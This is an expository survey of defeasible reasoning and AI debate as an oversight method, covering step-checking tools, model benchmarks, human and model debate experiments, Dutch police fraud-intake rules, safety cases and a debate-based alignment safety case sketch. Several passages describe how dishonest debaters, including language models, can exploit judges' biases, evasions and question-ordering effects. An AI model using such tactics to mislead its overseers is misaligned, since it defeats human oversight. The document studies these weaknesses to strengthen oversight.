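VeriCoT checks a chain after the model has finished it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, describe a program of the same name that checks each step as it appears and sends the model back if the step scores too low. The model must write every step in three parts: the earlier statements it uses, the unstated assumptions it relies on (such as "a father is a parent"), and the conclusion. The score is

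λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification,

where λ sets the weight of each part. Fidelity is 1 if the assumptions are acceptable, the other statements come from the problem and everything the step uses is consistent, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion, 0 if it refutes the conclusion or can't read the translation, and a fraction in between if it can't decide.

LogicTrack's solver tests consistency only among the statements that a step uses, a narrower test than VeriCoT's. One step could conclude from the alarm that the bridge is unsafe, and another could conclude from the inspection that it is safe. The solver would accept both because each step is consistent with the statements it uses. The model that judges whether the assumptions are acceptable would have to catch the conflict.

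Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight sets of problems, and it improved 133 of 168 scores. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 71 to 78 per cent. On the tax problems, the share of its steps that failed the solver's check fell from 33 to 11 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 60 to 73 per cent.

A higher pass rate also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. On LogiQA, a reading-comprehension test, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that passed the check rose from 54 to 84 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 62 to 55 per cent. A model that has to supply an assumption to make a step provable will often be able to find one, but that assumption may be false. The published scores don't establish that false assumptions caused the fall in accuracy.

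Unlike both programs, Chen and colleagues' tool looks outside the argument. It searches the web for evidence on each checkable claim and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant. If the sources conflict or it finds none, it flags the claim for a person to review. The search could uncover a defeater that neither debater mentioned, such as a newspaper report that the bridge has closed. But the tool tests claims one at a time. "The bridge passed in May" would survive the search because it is true, and the tool would miss a faulty gauge unless somebody had written about it.

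### Showing models a defeater

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when they receive a defeater. It uses generated conversations about invented things, so that models can't answer from memory. In a simple case, a model might be told that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, then asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. The model then receives new facts one at a time. Some support the conclusion, some defeat it and some are irrelevant. After each fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown, and an algorithm determines the correct answer.

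The study covers nine models, mostly open ones of small or medium size, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini for comparison. The 900 conversations contain 18,390 questions. Some test inheritance, where a category passes its properties down to its subcategories unless something blocks them. Others test chains of default rules and include disputes between a more reliable expert and a less reliable one. These default problems were harder for most models. The table shows how some of them did on default problems when their previous answer had been yes:

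| Model | Correct after a supporting fact | Correct after a defeating fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended thinking | 88% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B, without it | 98% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 4% |

Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias and find it in nearly all the models. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering almost removed the bias, but this may not work for every model, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still scored 20 per cent. On inheritance problems, GPT-5-mini answered correctly after 99.7 per cent of defeating facts and GPT-5.1 after 71 per cent.

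The low scores may exaggerate the danger for a debate judge. After a defeating fact, the expected answer is usually "no", and "unknown" counts as a mistake. But if the new fact only breaks a link in the reasoning, it is an undercutting defeater, and on Pollock's account "unknown" is the reasonable reply. GPT-5-mini labelled 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion. When the correct answer changed during a set of questions, the model ended on its original answer only 2 per cent of the time. Sadhu and colleagues describe such models as still answering yes, but on these figures GPT-5-mini may often have stopped saying "yes" without going as far as "no". GPT-5.1 is harder to defend, because it ended on its original answer in 43 per cent of such cases.

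The order of the questions also affected the answers. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked a model first whether the conclusion held and then whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened it. When they reversed the order for six models, the share of defeating facts that Gemma 4 31B labelled as weakening fell from 97 to 26 per cent. Another Gemma model showed no confirmation bias in the original order but a clear one in the reversed order. In a debate protocol, the judge's verdict on how an objection affects an argument could therefore depend on when the judge is asked for it.

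A dishonest debater could exploit other errors. On the easier inheritance problems, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36 per cent of irrelevant facts, compared with about 1 per cent for GPT-5.1. Llama 3.1 70B tended to react to negative wording. When a conclusion had already failed, it described 84 per cent of further negative-sounding facts as weakening the conclusion, although they changed nothing. In five of the nine models, each additional link between a new fact and the conclusion reduced the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, by up to six or seven percentage points. Bob may therefore do better to explain how the crack affects the final conclusion than to leave the judge to trace the connection.

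### What counts as a correct default inference

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference from *generics*, which are sentences such as "birds fly" that hold despite exceptions. They asked, for example, whether someone told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can defeasibly infer that Tweety flies, and whether they still can after learning that Tweety doesn't fly. Other items repeated the Nixon case or gave a specific rule that should override a general one, as with penguins and birds.

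Several leading models did well on many of the patterns, but results varied widely. Most models either treated generics as universal statements or had trouble separating defeasible inference from deduction. Either error could make a model a worse debate judge. If it treats "bridges that pass are safe" as "all bridges that pass are safe", it has no reason to check for exceptions, and if it requires deductive certainty, it will reject good defeasible steps.

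Asking for a chain of thought often lowered accuracy. Among models that scored above 75 per cent when answering directly, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points, though the change varied widely between models. Qwen3-32B's improvement in DERELAB may not contradict this, because a thinking mode built into the model is different from an instruction to reason step by step, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

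Kirkpatrick and Sterken designed these items to measure reasoning from stated premises, without background knowledge. In one item, the premises are that adults have driving licences and that Mary doesn't have one, and the question is whether one can defeasibly infer that Mary isn't an adult. The expected answer is yes. A model would lose a point if it withheld that answer because many adults don't drive, an exception the premises don't mention.

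The list of patterns also includes chaining. For example, sparrows are birds and birds fly, so by default sparrows fly. The bridge argument with the bad weld has the same form, so a high score on this pattern is no evidence that a model would flag a case like that.

### Splitting everyday inferences into parts

DERELAB and the generics study both use simplified sentences, while *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) uses descriptions of everyday scenes. For example, if a group of people is sitting around a rectangular table, a reader might guess that they are having a work meeting. Learning that they are toddlers weakens the guess. In the defeasible version of the task, a model receives the scene, the guess and an update, and classifies the update as strengthening or weakening the guess.

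Srikanth and Rudinger split each guess into its smallest claims, which they call atoms. In one example, the guess is that a garbage man is sweeping up where a can spilled, and the update is that the person is wearing a city uniform. The uniform strongly supports the claims that the person is a garbage man and that they are sweeping up a spill, but has no bearing on whether there is a can. A reader must weigh these effects to judge the whole guess. Srikanth and Rudinger find no strict rule for combining atoms in defeasible cases, and report that models' judgments are still not reliably consistent across atoms.

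Ordinary inference, which involves no update, does have strict rules for combining judgments of atoms. A scene entails a guess only if it entails every atom, and contradicts the guess if it contradicts any atom. Srikanth and Rudinger used these rules to compare judging the whole guess with judging each atom and combining the results. All six models they tested were less accurate with the combined judgments. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5 to 81.9 per cent, and the other models lost between two and nine percentage points. Natural Program's gains from narrower checking on mathematics therefore don't necessarily carry over to everyday language. The comparison is inexact because Srikanth and Rudinger split the conclusion and kept the whole scene in view, while Ling and colleagues reduced the set of premises.

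### Suspecting a defeater that nobody has shown

DERELAB, the generics study and the defeasible task with everyday scenes all test whether a model can recognize defeaters in the text it is given. None of them tests whether it can infer that an unstated defeater might exist. DERELAB can't test this because it uses invented words such as "Zibber", which give no basis for guessing what usually goes wrong. The step-checking programs don't test it either. VeriCoT and LogicTrack use models to supply what an argument leaves unstated, but only to find support for the argument, not defeaters.

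The everyday scenes could provide a first test. People wrote the updates for that collection by looking at a scene and a guess, then thinking of something that would weaken the guess. A researcher could give a model the same task, hide the human answers, and count how often it produced the same kind of exception. This would show whether a model can produce an exception, such as the people at the table being toddlers, but not whether it can estimate how often that exception holds, because the updates are invented and the scenes have no true answer. Measuring that would require real cases with known outcomes, such as inspection records for bridges that engineers later examined more closely.

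## Experiments with whole debates

Most experiments on single steps leave out the opponent, whose job is to point out defeaters the judge hasn't thought of. A whole debate includes an opponent who is trying to win, so researchers can observe whether the missing context reaches the judge. Few have measured this directly. Researchers usually report how often judges pick the right answer, but a judge can be right without hearing about a defeater, or hear about it and still be wrong.

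### OpenAI's rules for objections

For their 2019 debates, Barnes and colleagues settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which are confusing but need little mathematics. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The early debates were free exchanges of short statements, and they did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with another question.

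The team then moved to the recursive format, in which a contested objection can become the topic of the next round. Debaters could object to an opponent's individual claims or to how those claims fit together. A debater who conceded an objection had to add it to their own argument.

Suppose Alice argues that the bridge is safe because it passed in May, and Bob objects that a sensor reported a crack this morning. If Alice concedes, her argument now includes the crack and the judge can take it into account. If she contests the objection, the next round is about whether the objection is good. The judge then decides whether her claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than her claim alone.

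This comparison suits defeasible steps because Bob only has to show that the judge would be better informed by knowing about the crack, even if both of Alice's premises are true. He could also win by mentioning the faulty gauge, although it doesn't show that the bridge is unsafe. A true remark about the colour of the railings should lose because it wouldn't help the judge.

The rules offer less protection when Bob says nothing. If no contested objection remains, the judge must assume that there are no other obvious objections they would have accepted. This assumption is reasonable only if Bob would have found such an objection. The judge must also assume that the conceded objections would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this instruction was wrong, because a debater with a 90 per cent chance of winning has little reason to risk the debate by contesting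 a minor objection, even a false one, and may concede it.

Bob also has to choose his objections carefully. The rules didn't specify which contested objection the debate should pursue, and the team made the test harder by letting the dishonest debater choose. If Bob raises both the crack and a doubtful complaint about the paint, and Alice contests both, she can have the debate pursue the complaint about the paint.

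### The iceberg and cross-examination

Narrowing the debate to one objection made another problem worse. Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, often too few to fix the meaning of an unfamiliar term. The iceberg argument, whose key phrase changed meaning between steps, had this form:

1. When the trapped air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over.

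Some invented figures show how each step can pass. Suppose the iceberg contains 90 kilograms of ice and floats in a tub of fresh water that is full to the brim. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so 90 litres of the iceberg must be below the waterline. (The air weighs almost nothing.) When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks lower:

| Below the waterline | Before | After |
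|---|---|---|
| Ice | 70 litres | 90 litres |
| Trapped air | 20 litres | none |
| Total | 90 litres | 90 litres |

No single meaning of "the iceberg" makes both steps true. If it means only the ice, its displacement rises from 70 to 90 litres and the first step is true. If it means the ice and the air together, the second step is true, because a larger total displacement would push water over the edge. But that total stays the same, so the first step is false and nothing spills.

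Bob could explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues report that this did not seem to work reliably. Their remedy was cross-examination. Bob puts a short question to a copy of Alice as she was just after writing her argument, before she knew which step he would attack. He can ask it several times and quote whichever answer he likes to the judge. In this case he asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice:

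- If the copies say only the ice, Bob attacks the second step, because more ice below the waterline doesn't imply a larger total.
- If they say the ice and the air, he attacks the first step, because the total hasn't increased.
- If they disagree with one another, he quotes the contradiction.

A copy might also refuse to answer or call the question badly framed. The researchers hoped Bob could then rephrase the question and, if necessary, quote the evasion.

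The quoted answer adds one piece of context that the round would otherwise lack. In the bridge example, Bob could likewise ask a copy of Alice whether anything relevant has happened since May. If she said no, he could refute her by pointing to the crack, and if she said yes, her answer would lead the judge to it. But her answers establish only what she meant and what she is willing to assert, so they cannot reveal a flaw in the weld that neither debater knows about.

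Human debaters cannot be copied, as the procedure requires, so the team approximated it. If Alice's answer surprised Bob, the debate returned to the earlier round, Alice committed to an answer, and they continued from there. This relied on both players acting in good faith. The team had not tested another version, in which a partner who had left the room answered the question.

In the idealised model of debate, cross-examination extends the range of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in exponential time. The evidence from the human debates is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seemed promising in several examples. Their target was for judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes, but they reported no accuracy figure.

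Cross-examination also doesn't help an honest debater who can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, to conclude that the water from one pipe would go farther. The honest side could reply that such a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible, which is a rebutting defeater in Pollock's terms. But Barnes could not find an undercutting defeater, the reason the principle did not support that conclusion. The team wanted each debate to be decided by one very small claim, and an honest debater in this position doesn't know which claim to attack.

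### Debates about stories the judge had not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the source text from the judge. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and defended different answers to a question about it, which always required more than a sentence or two of the story to answer. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. In Ought's experiments, opponents could reply only in quotations, but these debaters could also explain what a quotation meant. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

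The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. The participants, who included 12 members of New York University's debate team, produced these results:

| Format | Sessions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
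| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

The difference between the first two rows is statistically significant, though the team introduced consultancy partway through the study and the group of debaters changed over time. The debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of a story on average, so an opponent can apparently select useful context from a long document. The GPT-4 results are now of historical interest. The GPT-4 debaters quoted less than half as much per round as the human debaters and often repeated themselves.

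Of the whole-debate experiments, this one has the most direct bearing on hidden defeaters, because Michael and colleagues also examined why judges went wrong. Each wrong verdict could have several causes. Among the wrong verdicts in human debates, these were some of the commonest:

| What happened | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
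| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The honest debater did not respond to the other's arguments | 21% |

The first row comes closest to counting the defeaters that the opponent failed to reveal. The percentages correspond to 11 of about 24 wrong verdicts, or 7 per cent of all the debates. In those 11 cases the debater had the story, could quote from it and wanted to win, but the judge still didn't hear something that mattered. The second row concerns whether the judge recognises the point once somebody makes it, which is also necessary for an opponent to help.

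Neither figure measures how often hidden defeaters occur, because "important evidence" includes passages that would have supported the right answer without defeating any particular step of the wrong one. The analysis also covers only debates that ended in a wrong verdict, so it can't show how often omitting important evidence leads to one. It could be every time, but if honest debaters omitted equally important evidence in 40 other debates and won anyway, the opponent would be much less reliable than 7 per cent suggests.

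In human consultancies, where the judge could question only the consultant, 52 per cent of wrong verdicts involved key evidence that the judge could not get from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as experts become more skilled, but they expect more skilled honest debaters to omit less. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also improve, and that their own debaters may have missed some effective dishonest strategies.

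### When the judge can see the whole problem

Some later experiments hide nothing from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave language models 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. Another instance of the same model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which could see both the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic.

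The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Debate improved this score in three of the five pairings:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
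| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

(The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two columns cover only cases where the judge's verdict was correct.)

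In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings cannot establish a general rule.

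These results concern debate accuracy in general. A critic might point out an input that makes a program fail, but the judge already has the program and could in principle find that input. The study is still relevant to what happens after Bob speaks. A judge can confirm a failing input by working through the code, but it can't confirm a crack that way because it can't inspect the sensor's reading. If a useful judge tests objections, withholding the source makes that harder.

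Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening positions reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The replies may have mattered little here because the proposers had few false objections to correct. The critics chose their own positions, and when they erred, they mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing faults. A reply can still change the verdict, as when the second gauge shows that the bridge is safe or when Alice invents a story about false alarms.

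### Judges who don't know the subject

A judge may also lack general knowledge that the debaters have. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological developments that are not widely known. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The debaters' only advantage was that their model was more capable, as no source text was hidden from the judges.

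Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. With debate, human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. The comparison between the two formats is less certain. The percentages imply groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, so chance could easily produce the nine-point difference in final accuracy. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

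The title overstates the results for language models, which varied. When the researchers did not assign the models a starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a change that could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Many of these models already knew most of the answers, so debate could do more harm than good.

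Carro and colleagues show that debate can correct people's beliefs about unfamiliar subjects, which gives some hope that it can also reveal defeaters that are matters of general knowledge. But they did not record which facts the judges lacked, whether a debater mentioned them, or whether those facts changed anyone's mind. A judge who became more accurate may have learned of a decisive exception or may just have found one side more plausible.

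The experiments also tested several judges per debate. Combining human verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further benefit. A vote can correct for one judge's lapse of attention, but not for a defeater that nobody mentions, because every judge is then missing the same fact.

Discussion can suppress a defeater that one judge has recognised. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 27.8 per cent of the time. A protocol that relies on one judge noticing a defeater should therefore not fill the panel with copies of the same model.

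### Persuasive wording in detective debates

Judges' weaknesses matter even when an opponent is present. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they had not read. Two language models with equal access to the story accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. Each model gave a selection of favourable facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal.

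For each of four stories, the researchers wrote a plain debate and 16 altered versions. In each altered version, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four devices: repeated appeals to the opening facts, unnecessary length, fallacious reasoning or technical-sounding jargon. The side accusing the culprit used the device in half of these versions, and the other side used it in the rest. Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any single device.

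This is mainly evidence about persuasion. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out the fallacy or the empty jargon. They also kept only altered debates that moved at least one of six language models towards the favoured side and moved none away, which probably made the effect larger than it would be for devices picked at random.

The plain debates were not very informative either, since judges were right about 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Michael and colleagues' judges did far better without having read the stories, but they could ask questions and extend the debate, and many had experience of competitive debating. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference accounts for the gap.

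In Liu and colleagues' format, a rebuttal could not introduce new evidence, which could keep a defeater hidden. If Bob realised only after hearing Alice's argument that an unmentioned fact would defeat it, he could not use that fact. The published results don't show how often this mattered.

One story does show judges discounting evidence. A diamond necklace has disappeared, and marks left in the carpet by a guest's pointed heels point to the thief. Another guest, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Fifty judges explained their verdicts. Of the 34 who relied on physical evidence, 29 chose correctly, compared with four of the other 16. Many of those who chose wrongly reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. One wrote that the pockets offered a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet, so that judge knew of the evidence against the inference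 but gave it too little weight.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an effect of speaking order. But each story used the same order in all its versions, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, which may have differed in difficulty. Separating the two explanations would require presenting the same story in both orders.

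Judges' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. A judge who is missing a decisive fact may have no reason to feel unsure. In Carro and colleagues' human debates, judges who reported at least 75 per cent confidence were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

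### Planting a known defeater

None of these experiments measures how often an opponent reveals a hidden defeater and how often the judge believes it. To measure this, an experimenter would have to know where the defeaters are, which means planting them. One of Liu and colleagues' stories contains a suitable case. A schoolboy has disappeared, and his mother says she came home to find his packed lunch still on the kitchen counter. A reader would normally believe her, but earlier in the story his friends saw the lunch in his school locker, so her account is false.

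The experimenter could prepare three versions of such a story. In the first, the lunch is in the locker. In the second, nobody finds a lunch there, and the mother is telling the truth. In the third, the lunch is in the locker, but a label shows it is from the day before, so it no longer undermines her account. Both debaters would read the whole story, while the judge would see only what they chose to reveal. The mother's statement would appear in every version, and an inference from it to her innocence would look the same to the judge each time.

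The experimenter would then count what happens to each planted defeater. With invented figures, the record for 200 debates about the first kind of story might be:

| Stage | Debates remaining |
|---|---|
| The story contains the defeater | 200 |
| The opponent notices it | 180 |
| The opponent raises it | 150 |
| The judge believes it | 120 |
| The judge still believes it after the reply | 108 |

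Debate would have caught 54 per cent of the defeaters, and the table would show the stage at which it missed the rest, which an overall accuracy figure would not. If opponents fail to notice defeaters, they need more time or ability. If they notice them but stay silent, the rules or the scoring may discourage them from speaking. If judges hear them but don't believe them, the judges may need to see the source.

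The second version would show how often a dishonest opponent can persuade the judge of a defeater that doesn't exist, and the third would show how often the honest debater restores a good inference. Without these versions, a judge who believed every objection would appear perfect. The experimenter should also run the first version with no opponent, to see how often judges become suspicious unaided. Another run should let the judge see the whole story, to see how many errors come from poor reasoning.

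In the experiments from 2023 and 2026, judges read whole debates, so the results don't show what happens when a judge sees only the last step. Testing that needs a separate comparison, which could use the same debates with two groups of judges. One group would read the full transcript and the other only the final round. If the locker appears only in an earlier round, the second group would miss it even though the opponent made no mistakes.

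The cost would be moderate, since about 310 debates with planted defeaters would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 72 per cent to within five percentage points. The defeaters should range from facts that fit in one sentence to patterns spread across a document. The dishonest debater should be able to choose which of several flawed arguments to present.

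## Systems in use that must allow for unknown exceptions

Experimenters who plant defeaters know how many there are to find, but people who rely on defeasible steps in their work don't, and at some point they have to stop looking for exceptions and decide. The Netherlands Police and safety engineers have both had to work out when to stop.

### How the police question a complainant

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints a year about online trade, many of them about goods that never arrived. When the police launched an automated intake tool in September 2019, Security Management's *Hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting* reported that about 10,000 of the 42,000 complaints received each year involved no crime. The old web form also collected incomplete information, so analysts often had to contact complainants again.

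The tool applies defeasible rules. In a simplified example from Odekerken and colleagues, someone who paid for a product, received nothing after a long enough wait, and was not dealing with a trusted web shop is usually a victim of fraud. This rule already accounts for two exceptions, a late parcel and a shop on the trusted list. Another simplified rule, from Odekerken's thesis, also requires that the seller used a deceptive trick, such as a fake tracking code.

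An interview proceeds as follows:

1. The complainant describes what happened in their own words.
2. The tool picks out facts by matching patterns in the text, and the complainant corrects any mistakes.
3. The tool checks whether any further answer could change the outcome, which is the test for status stability.
4. If so, it asks a question that could matter, adds the answer to the facts and returns to line 3.
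5. If not, it stops, gives its advice and explains it.

In Odekerken's invented example, someone complains that they ordered a PlayStation from a seller in Aberdeen and have waited two weeks. The complaint doesn't mention payment, so the tool asks about it. If the complainant hasn't paid, no other answer could make this a case of fraud under the rules, so the interview ends. If they have paid, the tool asks more questions, for example about the shop.

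### The rule set and its run times

The police system has 43 rules and 60 literals (statements such as "the complainant paid", or their negations), and the tool can query 30 of the literals. Most rules have one or two conditions, and none has more than five.

Odekerken and colleagues tested their exact algorithms on these rules with 351 sets of answers, each a random selection of up to 14 facts that did not contradict one another. They call this real-world data, but only the rules came from the police, so the timings may differ for actual complaints.

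| Task | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Check stability, earlier approximation | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Check stability, exact method | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Decide whether one question is relevant, exact method | 0.17 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

The approximation gave the wrong stability label to 69 of 1,689 possible outcomes, or about 4 per cent. It erred only on the side of caution, by labelling stable outcomes as unstable. The live system that Odekerken describes uses the approximation.

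The exact stability check is also fast on larger rule sets. On artificial sets with 5,000 literals, it took one second on average, compared with 82 seconds for the approximation. Choosing the next question is much harder. With 150 literals, the exact method for relevance solved only 13 of 75 artificial problems within the limits of ten minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory. In a debate with many open questions, it might therefore be practical to check whether the debate can stop, but not to work out which question to ask next.

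### Why the police can stop asking

The stopping rule works because experts wrote a closed list of questions. Specialists at the police fraud centre and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service helped develop the rules, using the article of the criminal code that defines fraud. The law limits which facts matter, complainants can answer most questions from memory, and the experts had no obvious reason to leave out an exception.

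The measurements cover how accurately and quickly the algorithms apply the rules, but not how often the rules omit an important exception. If the questions don't cover whether a neighbour took in the parcel, the tool could correctly find that no listed answer would change the outcome and still advise someone to report a fraud that never happened.

The police allow for such cases by leaving the final decision to people. One possible outcome is to consult a human expert, and according to the Dutch government's algorithm register, complainants can file a report whatever the tool's advice. Odekerken reports that people had used the system more than 300,000 times when she completed her thesis, and the register still listed it as in use in November 2025.

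The police use a different method to decide whether a web shop is malicious. No legal rule defines a malicious shop, and fraudsters adapt to the procedures for taking their sites offline. Odekerken and a colleague designed a tool that compares a shop with earlier cases and suggests a classification. An analyst can correct the tool and add new factors, so the list of relevant factors stays open.

Listing the exceptions is difficult even for fraud complaints. In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement* (2026), Scheffers split five researchers in AI and law into two groups and gave them 75 minutes to write rules. One group wrote that a tracking code suggests there was no trick, then added a stronger rule that a wrong tracking code suggests there was. Its members repeatedly changed their minds about which exceptions to include and whether a fact with no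 support should count as false or unknown. The other group could use a language model, which helped it start faster but produced rules that fitted the example complaints too closely. This group's final rules contained only reasons to find fraud. The participants were not fraud experts and were deliberately given too little time, so the study is better evidence of where rule-writers struggle than of how good the police rules are.

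### Safety cases that record doubts

To show that an aircraft or a power plant is safe enough, engineers often write a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument that breaks a main claim into subclaims and supports them with evidence. The subclaims usually support the main claim without guaranteeing it. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) warn that engineers who try only to prove a claim may overlook evidence against it, and they cite the crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example.

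One remedy is to write possible defeaters into the argument. In an example from Gohar and colleagues, the claim is that a small drone has enough charge to complete its mission, and the recorded defeater is that the battery monitor may be uncalibrated or inaccurate. Like the bridge's faulty gauge, an inaccurate monitor would undercut the claim without showing it to be false. In eliminative argumentation, engineers record such doubts and try to eliminate them one by one, so a reviewer can see any that remain. Engineers use "defeater" more broadly than Pollock did. *SmartGSN* (2024) quotes a definition that covers any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in the case.

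In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that a safety case should be indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge for a justification that no further true fact would overturn. Nobody can check this directly for a bridge or an aircraft, so engineers have to search thoroughly for doubts and satisfy themselves that no credible one could still change the decision. This resembles status stability, but engineers have to judge which doubts are credible, whereas the police algorithm checks a fixed list.

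### Using language models to find defeaters

Gohar and colleagues tested whether a language model could help with the search. They gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for all its defeaters, without examples or information about the system. The model was therefore in much the same position as an isolated judge who has to think of exceptions unaided. The claims came from two safety cases:

- The protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, had 61 claims and 103 known defeaters.
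- A drone's battery had six claims and 20 known defeaters.

In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully identified more than half of the known defeaters and partly identified more than a third. It missed fewer than 15 per cent, a total of 17 defeaters across the two cases. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The model had difficulty identifying defeaters that cast doubt on an assumption built into the claim. For example, one claim about the accelerator relied on monitoring a 10-megahertz signal. The engineers had asked whether this was the right signal, since a similar one might give a false reading, but the model missed this defeater.

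When Gohar and colleagues asked the model for more drone defeaters, it produced five reasonable ones that the engineers had not listed, including birds attacking the drone. It also produced redundant or far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints. Gohar and colleagues don't report how many, which a judge would need to know to decide how much attention to give the model's objections.

The five new defeaters also show that the engineers' list, which served as the answer key, was incomplete. A method biologists use to count fish could help estimate how many defeaters are still missing. Suppose one team finds 20 defeaters and a second, working independently, finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 60 per cent of the first team's defeaters. If it has also found 60 per cent of all defeaters, there are 15 / 0.6, or 25, in total. The two lists together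 contain 23, so about two are missing. But if some defeaters are hard for both teams to find, this estimate will be too low.

### What a hidden defeater does to the debate-based safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* applies this method to debate itself. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also published an edited version as a post. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it. The agent works in an offline data centre and sends out a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

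- Training by debate has brought the agent close to optimal play.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate from rising above ε while the agent is in use.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

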